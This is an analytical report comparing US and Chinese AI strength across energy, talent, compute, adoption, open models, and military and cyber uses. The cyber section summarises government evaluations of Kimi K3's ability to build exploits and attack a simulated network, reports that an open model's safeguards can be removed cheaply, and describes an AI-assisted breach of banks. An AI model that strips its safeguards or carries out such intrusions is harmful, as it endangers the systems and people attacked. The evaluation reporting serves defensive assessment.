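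China's strongest input is power. It generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, and in 2025 it added more than eight times as much new generating capacity, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. Heffernan believes energy will decide the contest and wants Washington to speed up permits and grid connections. He cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that American data centres will be about 49 gigawatts short of power by 2028. That would be a severe shortage, since ChinaTalk puts total expected US data-centre capacity at 56 gigawatts by the end of 2026.

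However, Heffernan's own figures weaken his conclusion. He estimates that by the end of 2026 all the chips Huawei has made since 2025 will be able to use at most a tenth of China's data-centre capacity. More power plants can't help much if there are too few chips to use the electricity. Qian adds in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that industry uses almost two thirds of China's electricity, so the national total overstates what is available for AI.

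Grid delays could still narrow the American lead if they left enough chips idle. The United States took 78 percent of new AI compute in the first half of 2026, so a lack of power had not yet deterred buyers. But some of those chips may still be waiting for a grid connection, and a shortage in 2028 would not show up in the 2026 figures. For now, China's power supply lets it run less efficient chips at an acceptable cost but does not replace the advanced chips it can't get.

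### Researchers

Many of the people who build American AI grew up in China. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* reports that more than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at NeurIPS, the field's main conference. Qian puts their share of the top researchers in the United States at 35.7 percent in 2025.

Most Chinese researchers who moved to America have stayed. Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them still did, a loss of just over 2 percent a year. Chinese labs pay about an eighth as much as American ones, and their shortage of chips leaves researchers less freedom to try new ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

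Recruitment is more worrying for the United States than retention. Rogelberg (2026), in *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI*, reports Stanford's finding that the number of AI experts moving to the United States has slowed to a trickle. More of the top researchers who studied in China are also staying there to work, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. Qian is probably right that this will make little difference to frontier models in the next year or two, but it could matter a lot over a decade, unless AI is doing most of the research by then.

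### Whether compute is decisive

Many American analysts think compute will settle the race. Janet Egan of the Center for a New American Security told TIME that limited access to advanced chips had been "the primary constraint on China's AI progress". Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by enforcing export controls and stopping distillation. Anthropic competes with the Chinese labs, so it would benefit from both policies.

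The worked example suggests that the lower end of Anthropic's range is plausible. At 18-fold annual growth, a 12-month lead requires 18 times the follower's effective compute, which is close to the 16-fold compute advantage that IFP reports. A 24-month lead requires 324 times as much. If China had equally efficient methods but could use only 1 percent as much compute as the United States, it would be about 19 months behind. A two-year lead would therefore almost certainly also require American labs to keep their best methods secret.

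Much recent progress came from better methods, which is the main evidence against compute being decisive. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that capabilities had grown in recent years mainly through algorithmic progress. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese report on the post, adds that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with far fewer.

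China has enough chips for a training run of that size. An H100 typically performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training. At that rate, 29,000 H100s could do 10^26 operations in 100 days. That many H100s would be about 1 percent of ChinaTalk's lower estimate of China's total compute.

But a lab needs compute for much more than the final run. Researchers find better methods by trying many that fail, and Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His comparison of OpenAI models shows why gains from better methods may still depend on chips. GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, when a model first learns from a huge body of writing. Yet o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's version of the ECI, and GPT-4o scored 127. Most of the gain came from later training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts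 problems and learns from the results. SemiAnalysis, cited by Qian, estimates that this later training took about 5 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute in early 2024 and would take 55 percent by late 2026.

A shortage of chips might also push labs to find more efficient methods. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that Chinese research shifted towards ways of saving compute after the 2022 controls. It doesn't show that Chinese researchers overtook better-equipped rivals. ChinaTalk cites Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who sees little reason to expect labs with less compute to find improvements faster, since labs with more can run more experiments.

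China could also pool its chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, notes that the compute in a single project is what matters, and estimated that OpenAI had only 5 to 10 percent of the world's advanced compute and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. By those figures, a national project with all of China's chips could match OpenAI. The project would have to take chips from companies that use them to serve customers, and make different kinds of chips in scattered data centres work together. Pooling may also not be enough for long, because Epoch AI expects the top American labs to have a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years.

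Compute is the best single explanation for why the United States stays ahead, but so far it has given the country a lead of only months. Whether that lead grows depends largely on how quickly new methods spread. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the evaluator METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR confidently ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, and its best guess was that AI was speeding up the research. If rivals can soon copy the resulting methods, the lead, measured in months, will shrink because everyone will make the same progress in less time.

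If the methods stay inside the company, or only work for labs with many chips, the gap will grow. For example, if the leader's efficiency rises sixfold a year and the follower's rises fourfold, while both triple their compute each year, a tenfold gap in effective compute becomes a 22-fold gap after two years. The follower would then need 15 months to reach the level the leader has at that point, up from 11 months at the start.

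## Who puts AI to use most widely

A lead in chips and models makes a country richer only if its people and firms use the models. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries rise by spreading a major new technology through their economies, and that inventing it first matters much less. By that standard, neither the United States nor China is a clear leader. Surveys disagree about which country uses AI more, China has far more factory robots, and American firms dominate the cloud services through which most businesses would adopt AI.

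### Ding's theory

The theory concerns general-purpose technologies, which keep improving, have uses in most industries and combine well with other inventions. Electricity is the standard example. Such a technology starts out in a few firms. To spread it, a country needs many ordinary engineers who can adapt it to mines, mills or banks, and the schools and training systems (which Ding calls "skill infrastructure") to produce them. Firms then take decades to change how they work. Productivity eventually rises across the whole economy, and the country where this happens fastest gains on its rivals. In the older "leading sector" theory, a country gains on its rivals by dominating a few new, fast-growing industries.

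*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's test of the two theories against three industrial revolutions and includes his reply. Britain led the first revolution because it had a large class of mechanical engineers, some of them trained at night lectures, who took machinery into many trades. In the second, Germany had the most celebrated chemical industry, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools. Japan is the most useful case because the theories predict different results. Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s, so the leading-sector theory implies that Japan should have overtaken the United States. It never did, which Ding attributes to computers spreading more widely through the American economy.

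David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up, because it had far fewer people and avoided economic reform. Ding replies that Japan's economy reached 71 percent of the size of America's in the early 1990s, while China's is now at about 65 percent. That is a good reply to Kang, but it doesn't settle whether slow computerisation was what held Japan back. Another reviewer, Daniel Drezner, objects that nobody can identify a general-purpose technology until long afterwards. Ding points to attempts to identify them early, such as counting how many kinds of patent use a technology's vocabulary.

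The theory favours the United States in AI. Ding judged that the country was better placed to have AI specialists throughout its economy, and ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers* summarises his view that China is much worse at diffusion than most people think. He reached that judgement before Beijing's big push for AI adoption in 2025, so it may need updating.

### Whether AI can pay off before it spreads

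In Ding's theory, a country gains from a technology as its use spreads. But a lab that uses a model in its own research may benefit greatly without selling it to anyone. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading American lab's effective workforce, most of it AI, will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. An intelligence agency could also gain from a single model that is good at breaking into networks, even if no other organisation in the country used AI.

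*When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, reports that some researchers see the beginnings of a loop in which AI improves itself, while others see people using more ordinary tools. METR's best guess that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research supports the first view, at least for that company.

Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who also reviewed Ding's book, ask whether AI is a special case because it replaces workers and could drive its own spread. This may be the more serious problem for the theory, which depends on a supply of trained people. If AI agents can adapt AI to each business, a country short of engineers could rent computing power instead of training more of them. America would then benefit less from its advantage in skills and more from its advantage in compute.

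The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, doubts that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage. He wants the United States to work out how to get companies and workers to use AI, and warns that China might otherwise do better once compute stops being the main bottleneck. Faster research improves a lab's models immediately, but a hospital gains nothing from better models until it changes how it treats patients. The objection is therefore strong for military power and the race to AGI, but weaker for national income.

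### How many people use AI

Microsoft publishes the most quoted international ranking of AI use. It covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S. Stalls* (2026). The ranking estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. A person counts as a user if they use it for at least 90 minutes a month, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *A livello globale, il 17,8% degli adulti in età lavorativa utilizza l'intelligenza* (2026).

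The table gives results for the second quarter of 2026 from Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* and ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*.

| Rank | Economy | Share using generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | United Arab Emirates | 73.3% |
| 2 | Singapore | 64.3% |
| 3 | Ireland | 49.9% |
| 4 | France | 49.6% |
| 5 | Norway | 49.4% |
| 12 | South Korea | 40.6% |
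| 21 | United States | 33.0% |
| 23 | Germany | 32.3% |
| – | World | 18.8% |

Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026* ranked the United States 24th in AI use, at 28.3 percent, a figure almost certainly taken from Microsoft's own data for the end of 2025. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that the country rose from 24th to 21st in early 2026, at 31.3 percent, which the company describes as a three-point gain.

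One explanation for the low American rank is size, since a small, centralised country can introduce new tools more easily. The divide between cities and the countryside, which Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* cites as a partial cause, can't explain much. Usage averaged 32.9 percent in metropolitan counties. If the whole country had matched that rate, it would still have trailed Austria, which had 34.1 percent in the first quarter.

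The ranking is also a poor measure of power. The Emirates have only about 11 million people. Ding's theory is about uses such as an engineer redesigning a production line with a chatbot, but the ranking gives the same weight to a resident planning a holiday with one.

### Why surveys of China and the United States disagree

Comparisons of AI use in the United States and China give opposite results. *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three: a poll by the software company SAS and Coleman Parkes Research, a McKinsey survey and an earlier edition of Microsoft's ranking. The Slovenian article *Zakaj Kitajsko manj skrbi distopija umetne inteligence kot ZDA?*, citing CNN, reports another that Morgan Stanley published in September 2026.

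| Study | What it counted | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAS and Coleman Parkes, July 2024 | Organisations using generative AI | 83% | 65% |
| McKinsey, March 2025 | Respondents using AI | 56% (Greater China) | 57% (North America) |
| Microsoft, November 2025 | Working-age people using AI | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| Morgan Stanley, September 2026 | Respondents using AI at least weekly | 80% | 54% |

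Definitions explain part of the conflict. Someone who asks a chatbot one quick question a week counts as a user for Morgan Stanley but not for Microsoft, which requires 90 minutes a month. But a stricter definition should lower both countries' figures by roughly similar proportions, and Morgan Stanley's figure is about twice Microsoft's for the United States but about five times Microsoft's for China. The studies are almost a year apart, but growth in use can't account for a difference that large, so at least one of them must be badly wrong about China.

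Microsoft's estimate for China is probably too low. Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that it relies partly on activity data from more than a billion Windows devices. Microsoft then adjusts for devices that run other software, but Windows data is a poor starting point for a country where people do so much on their phones. ETN notes that Microsoft does not yet count every new AI service, and that wider coverage in its next report should raise China's figure in particular. Morgan Stanley's result may be too high, since people who answer surveys about technology tend to use more of it than other people do.

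China has more AI users than the United States, even by Microsoft's figures. CSIS calculates from those figures that about 150 million people use AI in China and 58 million in the United States. A large number of users helps a company that wants customers or data, but the share of people who use AI matters more for productivity. China's share is 15.4 percent and would have to roughly double to match the current American share.

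### What firms get from AI

Evidence about companies is thinner. The SAS poll found that more Chinese organisations were using generative AI, but slightly more American ones had fully implemented it, which suggests that many of the Chinese projects were trials. The poll is also more than two years old.

CSIS treats McKinsey's percentages as shares of organisations, but they look more like shares of individual respondents. In Greater China, 25 percent used AI regularly for work and 31 percent used it for both work and personal purposes, which adds up to the 56 percent total. The North American figures of 15 and 42 percent add up to 57. If so, the survey found that office workers in the two regions were about equally likely to use AI, and it did not measure how many companies had changed their operations.

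Even within one country, the measured rate of AI use depends on which population is counted. *Ireland rises to third globally for AI adoption*, by Goron, describes two Microsoft studies of Ireland. One put AI use at 49.9 percent of working-age people, and the other put it at 63 percent of workers. Only 40 percent of the workers said they had received enough training or guidance.

Adoption also doesn't guarantee a return. Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms’ Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026) reports a September survey of 205 executives in China, in which almost half of companies said that AI had returned less than they had hoped. Many could not calculate their return. The survey is small and has no American counterpart, so it doesn't show that China is behind, but it shows why counting users can't establish who is gaining most from AI.

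### AI Plus

China's State Council set national targets for AI adoption in August 2025. Its guideline on AI Plus calls for AI devices, agents and other applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. China is supposed to have an "intelligent economy" by 2035.

Ministries have followed with plans for their own sectors. In January 2026, China's industry ministry (MIIT) published its *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* with the backing of several other agencies. One of those agencies supervises the largest state-owned companies, so Beijing can press them to adopt AI even if they don't expect a profit. According to Brookings, the latest five-year plan names "embodied AI", meaning AI in robots, vehicles and other machines, as a target industry.

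The penetration targets measure how many people and organisations have the technology, so a factory that installs an AI agent but doesn't use it could help meet them. Local officials who want to please Beijing also have a reason to count generously. Victor Seow, a historian who reviewed Ding's book, asks what counts as successful uptake and by whose metrics, and his question applies here too. If China announces in 2027 that it has passed 70 percent, that will be weak evidence of higher productivity.

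Still, some results are visible. Residents of Chinese cities deal with AI "digital employees" at local government offices, students photograph their homework for instant feedback, and robots deliver parcels to hotel guests' doors.

### Robots and vehicles

China's clearest lead is in factory robots. It had 2,027,200 in operation in 2024, more than five times the American total of 393,700, according to CSIS. It also installed 54 percent of the world's new factory robots that year, according to Stanford's index, as cited in ciw.news' *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*.

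China's lead in factory robots is smaller than it looks, because China has about four times as many people as the United States and only about a quarter more robots per person. Most of these robots also use little AI and repeat programmed movements. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The State of Industrial Robotics* (2026) finds that Japanese and European firms hold about 85 percent of the market for traditional industrial robots, though China's share is growing and Chinese firms compete better in cheaper, more flexible models. The robots matter mainly because a factory that already has them, and technicians who understand them, can later add better software more easily than one with neither.

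Humanoid robots are still rare. Unitree, UBTech and AgiBot are competing to produce thousands of them, and Tom's Hardware's *Robotics and world models are AI's next frontier* puts deployments of the new AI-driven robots at almost 13,000 in 2025. That is less than 1 percent of the number of ordinary robots in Chinese factories. Unitree makes most of its money from education, which suggests that many buyers are studying the robots and not yet replacing workers with them. CSET's *Physical AI* cautions that robots need mature software, hardware and data to move through changing surroundings, and that these don't yet exist at scale.

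The United States and China are closer in vehicles. Brookings says Waymo and Tesla are widely accepted as world leaders in autonomous driving, but finds that Chinese carmakers are advancing faster than Detroit's. Baidu, WeRide and Pony.ai are taking their driverless taxis to cities abroad. China also has more companies in the field, and its suppliers can make sensors, batteries and motors cheaply for both cars and robots.

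RAND compiled a dataset of 1,181 companies that develop AI for its August 2026 study, *AI Development in the United States and China*, though Zhou (2026) calls it a survey in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*. Only about a fifth of the firms in each country build foundation models, the general models that others adapt. American developers concentrate more on software, health care, scientific research and cybersecurity, and Chinese developers more on robotics, autonomous driving, manufacturing, transport and energy.

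The dataset is better evidence than government plans or the activities of a few famous labs. But it covers companies that sell AI rather than those that use it, and a count of companies gives a start-up with one prototype the same weight as Waymo. It shows which areas Chinese developers are focusing on, but gives little indication of how many factories have bought their products.

### Chinese open models abroad

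Chinese labs have spread their technology fastest by giving it away. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported in March 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen was the largest family of models on Hugging Face, with more than 100,000 derivatives (versions modified by other people). Brookings finds that Chinese models have overtaken American ones on the site in total downloads and, since early 2026, in new derivatives. Meta's Llama used to be the standard choice.

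Hugging Face's download and derivative counts are imperfect measures of how widely a model is used. An automated system may download one model thousands of times, while a company that downloads it once may serve a million customers. Many derivatives are compressed copies or hobby projects. The counts also exclude closed models, including most of the best American ones, so they show who leads among open models, not whose AI the world uses most.

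Traffic is a closer measure of actual use. OpenRouter passes developers' requests to models from many companies. *State of AI* (2025), by OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, found that Chinese open models rose from about 1 percent of OpenRouter's weekly traffic in late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, with an average of 13 percent over the year. Those numbers are a year old, and Chinese models have improved a great deal since.

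OpenRouter attracts developers who like to switch models and look for low prices, so its traffic probably overstates the Chinese share among large companies, which often buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But it also leaves out everyone who runs a Chinese model on their own computers. OpenRouter's data measures the amount of text rather than spending. If Chinese models cost 5 percent as much as American ones, as Edelman's contacts told him, 30 percent of the traffic would bring in only about 2 percent of the spending.

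Ordinary chatbot users may choose differently from developers. Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), in *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, examine what draws people to U.S. and Chinese chatbots, using RAND data on website visits in 135 countries from April 2024 to May 2025. They doubt that embassies can sway everyday users or that price has much effect, since most people use free versions. Chinese models have also largely caught up with U.S. models in the number of languages they support. The website data exclude phone apps and products that run a Chinese model under another name. Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025* reports that DeepSeek is gaining ground in Africa and that the trend may accelerate.

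China's gains from this adoption are less certain. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements and then to wider use. This happens with software, since outside developers publish tools and modifications that Chinese labs can adopt. But a company in Kenya that runs Qwen on its own servers sends Alibaba neither money nor data. The commission's other loop, in which Chinese factories and robots generate specialised training data, seems more likely to give China something that rivals can't download. *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) treats the influence gained through open models as important enough that Washington should support American ones and encourage more permissive licences.

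### Whether the two countries run different races

Chan argues that the evidence is mixed because China is making "a fundamentally different bet" on AI from the American pursuit of AGI. Alibaba, for example, makes its models more efficient by storing their numbers less precisely, which can halve the memory they need without hurting performance. That makes it easier to run them outside large data centres, perhaps even on a phone. ByteDance and ZTE already sell a phone whose assistant operates other apps for its owner, though such phones have had trouble getting access to major apps like WeChat.

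CSIS accepts that the strategies differ but doubts that China's strategy gives it an advantage in diffusion. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold more than half of the world's cloud market, while Chinese companies have been slow to move to the cloud, so their software is harder to upgrade all at once. The two economies also depend on each other. American firms that use Qwen, a Chinese model, add to the American adoption rate, and Chinese technology companies raise money from American investors.

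Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group, compare China with a wider group of advanced economies, the "G7+", in eight parts of the industry:

| Part of the industry | Who is ahead |
|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant |
| Energy | China leads |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant |
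| AI models | Parity |
| Connectivity infrastructure | G7+ slight edge |
| Connected devices | China dominant |
| Digital applications and services | G7+ dominant |

"Parity" in models is generous to China, whose models lag by several months, and the United States alone would look weaker than the advanced economies do as a group. The rows on use contradict the common summary that America invents and China applies, since they show China ahead in devices that use AI and the advanced economies ahead in software.

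The idea of separate races can also be overstated. Chan himself attributes China's approach partly to a shortage of chips and money, so Chinese labs might spend like American ones if they could. The heads of DeepSeek and Alibaba talk about AGI, and American companies sell coding assistants and office tools. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) better describes the rivalry as one contest between two whole economic systems, in which the United States is ahead in frontier models and the use of advanced compute, and China has engineers, cheap models and control of critical parts of the supply chain.

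In Foreign Affairs, Kahl expects a lasting split between two AI powers, with neither able to dominate the technology. The evidence on adoption fits that forecast well, because neither country can quickly copy the other's strengths, such as America's cloud companies and China's network of component suppliers. The strongest objection, which also applies to Ding's theory, is that one country's labs could use AI to speed up their own research, keep the methods secret, and break the balance long before most firms had learned to use the models they already have.

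## Who leads in military and cyber uses

American labs lead in AI for cyberattack and cyberdefence, with Chinese models about five months behind, according to the latest public evidence. Five months may be a long time when one successful break-in can do lasting harm. It is much harder to say which country's armed forces use AI better, because most of the public evidence is about what they want to buy.

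### Why a few months can matter

A company that adopts a better model three months after its competitor usually loses about three months of benefit. In security, however, one side's gain is often the other side's loss. A state with a model that finds software flaws nobody else can find could repair its own systems and break into other people's before their owners know the flaws exist. Rivals that later get an equally good model could find and fix the same flaws, but they couldn't take back the secrets they had lost. This is the reasoning behind Furman's exception for security.

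A short lead also helps defenders. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare before attackers can download models with similar abilities. A five-month gap would be enough for a bank that can repair its systems in two months, but not for a hospital that needs a year. In August 2026 more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Some signatories sell AI and security services, so they stand to gain from the alarm, but the warning is consistent with UK AISI's measurements.

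The main counter-argument is that armed forces adopt technology slowly. They have to buy a model, secure it, test it and train people to use it, and by then the labs may have released several better ones. *China's Military AI Wish List*, a CSET study (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), warns that having the most advanced models doesn't mean the United States will beat China at putting AI into military service.

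This objection is strong for weapons and command systems, which have to work with much other equipment. It is weaker for cyber operations, because a small team can start using a new model as soon as it gets access. But cyber operations also require more than a good model. The Defense Department's *Annual Report to Congress* (2025) on China's military describes how Chinese hacking campaigns such as Volt Typhoon got deep into critical American infrastructure in 2024, when China's best models were well behind the leading ones.

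### Kimi K3's cyber results

In July 2026, a week after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, the British and American testing centres published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which used two tests. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning a known software flaw into a working attack, using 41 flaws in one component of Google's Chrome browser. The other test simulates a company network of about 20 computers, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The table combines the centres' results with figures from The Decoder.

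| Result | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench tasks in which the model gained full control | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average steps completed on the network | 17 of 32 | 11 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | – | 6 and 7 for the best models |

The ExploitBench gap is far too large to be due to chance, although 41 flaws in one component may not represent software in general. The network result is less precise, because with one success in ten attempts, K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The average number of steps probably understates the American lead, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, as TechInformed points out.

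The tests may understate how dangerous K3 is in practice relative to its American rivals. The testers switched off the American models' external safeguards, which remain on in the public versions, while K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The difference in what an ordinary user could do is therefore smaller than the scores suggest.

The tests also measure success per attempt, while an attacker may try many times. If K3 succeeds in 10 percent of attempts and each attempt is independent, 22 attempts give it a 90 percent chance of at least one success. A model that succeeds 70 percent of the time needs only two attempts to reach that chance. Retrying works less well against a real company, whose staff may notice the failures. The simulated network had no defenders and was deliberately built with a way to break in, and the test did not penalise actions that would set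 off alarms. The testers also gave the models their initial access. They concluded only that K3 could attack small, weakly defended companies on its own, which does not show that it could break into a bank.

### Why K3 looked weaker in cyber than in general

K3 came close to Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index, yet its ExploitBench score was less than half that of the leading American models. The Decoder suggests that distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may explain the difference. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training K3 on Fable's outputs. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so those outputs would contain few examples of that skill. This explanation is plausible, but K3 would also have scored badly if Moonshot had put little effort into cyber training.

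Timing explains at least as much. UK AISI reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen, both in April 2026. K3's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index put it level with American models from February and March, just before those jumps. A model about five months behind would be expected to do much worse than the leaders on cyber tests in July, so K3's cyber results seem roughly in line with its Epoch score.

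UK AISI's tests of earlier open models also suggest a lag of months. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. UK AISI considers the network comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind.

### The gap after July

By September 2026, a Chinese model had reportedly closed most of the gap that K3 had left. According to a joint investigation by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the CCP, an American AI developer found that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. The investigation's foreword does not name the developer. The committees add that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, rated the Z.ai model the most capable open-weight model for cyber so far.

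The committees overstate their evidence when they conclude that Americans can no longer assume Chinese models are safely six months behind in cyber. Z.ai matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview about five months after its announcement in April, which is within the lag of four to seven months that UK AISI had already measured. The leaders had also advanced by then. In early September OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber ability and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest skills, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

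When Z.ai publishes a model's weights, it weakens the American advantage but doesn't give China an exclusive one, because criminals and other governments can download the same model. The committees estimate that removing the model's safeguards costs a few thousand dollars in computing. An open model is therefore a poor source of secret military advantage, though Chinese developers could have stronger, unreleased models.

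Furman's claim that the second-best model "just may not work" in security also needs qualifying. The committees cite public reports that an attacker used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model to breach several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in the autumn. Having the best model probably matters most against well-defended targets, since a weaker one can be enough against others.

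### Weaknesses in widely used cryptography

The strongest recent sign of what the American labs can do is a joint statement of December 5, 2026. In it, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models in recent months. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and lets a computer check who sent a message. The companies have not named the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They say the public faces no immediate threat and that the weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which rest on different mathematics.

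Anthropic had published related work in July. Its paper *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how its researchers used Mythos Preview to find better attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The weaknesses disclosed in December are potentially much more serious because they concern cryptography that is in use.

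The statement supports the view that Anthropic and OpenAI hold the strongest models and that neither has a clear lead over the other. It is weaker evidence about China. No Chinese lab has announced a similar discovery, but a government that learned of one might exploit it quietly. The two companies found weaknesses independently, which suggests that a third with a comparable model could do the same. The companies warn that "American labs are not the only research labs".

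A brief lead in cryptography could have lasting effects. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended, but many other organisations will probably take longer. If the weaknesses are practical to exploit, a state that knows about them could read some protected messages until those organisations switch. It could also decode messages it recorded years ago, since new cryptography can't protect old copies. Probasco and colleagues found a sign that China's military wants to do this. One of its purchase requests concerned testing encryption methods and probably referred to a standard the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013.

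The American advantage also depends on the security of the companies' computers, because a rival that stole one of their most capable models could erase a lead of months within a day. Newsit's *Κοινή ανακοίνωση OpenAI και Anthropic* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that both labs are at or slightly below the third level of RAND's five-level security scale. At that level they can resist ordinary attacks but not espionage by foreign states. Anthropic and OpenAI say they have since tightened security around their most capable models.

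Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026) cites a New York Times report that the US National Security Agency asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography work. The companies argue that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries.

### AI in the American armed forces

In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform meant to give millions of its military and civilian staff access to commercial AI. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) reports that Google's Gemini was the first model on the platform and that xAI's Grok was due to follow in early 2026. Staff would be able to use Grok with sensitive but unclassified information. The platform's first users gave it mixed reviews.

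The choice of suppliers supports the argument about slow adoption. xAI has never held the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Google has held it only briefly, so soldiers did not get the best model first even though the country has the best labs. As in business, having access to a model also does not mean that people use it.

The United States also has the Maven Smart System, which Probasco and colleagues list among the world's AI decision-support systems, alongside Israel's Lavender and Ukraine's Delta. Such systems gather and analyse information to help commanders decide what to do, and sometimes what to attack. They are closer to combat than office chatbots are, and armed forces disclose less about how well they perform.

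### AI in the Chinese armed forces

China's military, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), wants to use AI in almost everything it does. Probasco and colleagues studied more than 9,000 AI-related purchase requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The PLA asked for software to find ships and submarines, predict political unrest, make fake videos and support commanders' decisions. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many of the projects would help China counter American strengths at sea and in space. The PLA also hopes that decision-support software will make up for weaknesses it sees in its officers.

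Most of the requests had small budgets, and many had deadlines of only three to six months. This suggests they were for trials, which could help the PLA learn quickly what works. However, many requests required bidders to have operated for at least three years, which excludes some of the newest companies.

The PLA now also asks for leading Chinese models by name. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help control groups of unmanned vehicles. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counts dozens of requests for DeepSeek-based tools in about six months of 2025.

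These systems may be far from the frontier. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research with DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. Those models have 70 billion and 32 billion parameters, and Alibaba already had a Qwen model several times larger. A small model can still be good enough to sort images or translate intercepted messages, and it is easier to run on a secure military network.

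American technology also helps the PLA, so an American lead at the frontier can strengthen China too. WireScreen, a company that studies Chinese business records, found 540 requests for specific AI chips in military tenders from 2019 to 2025, according to The Wire China. Nearly half were for two Nvidia models now under export controls. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence.

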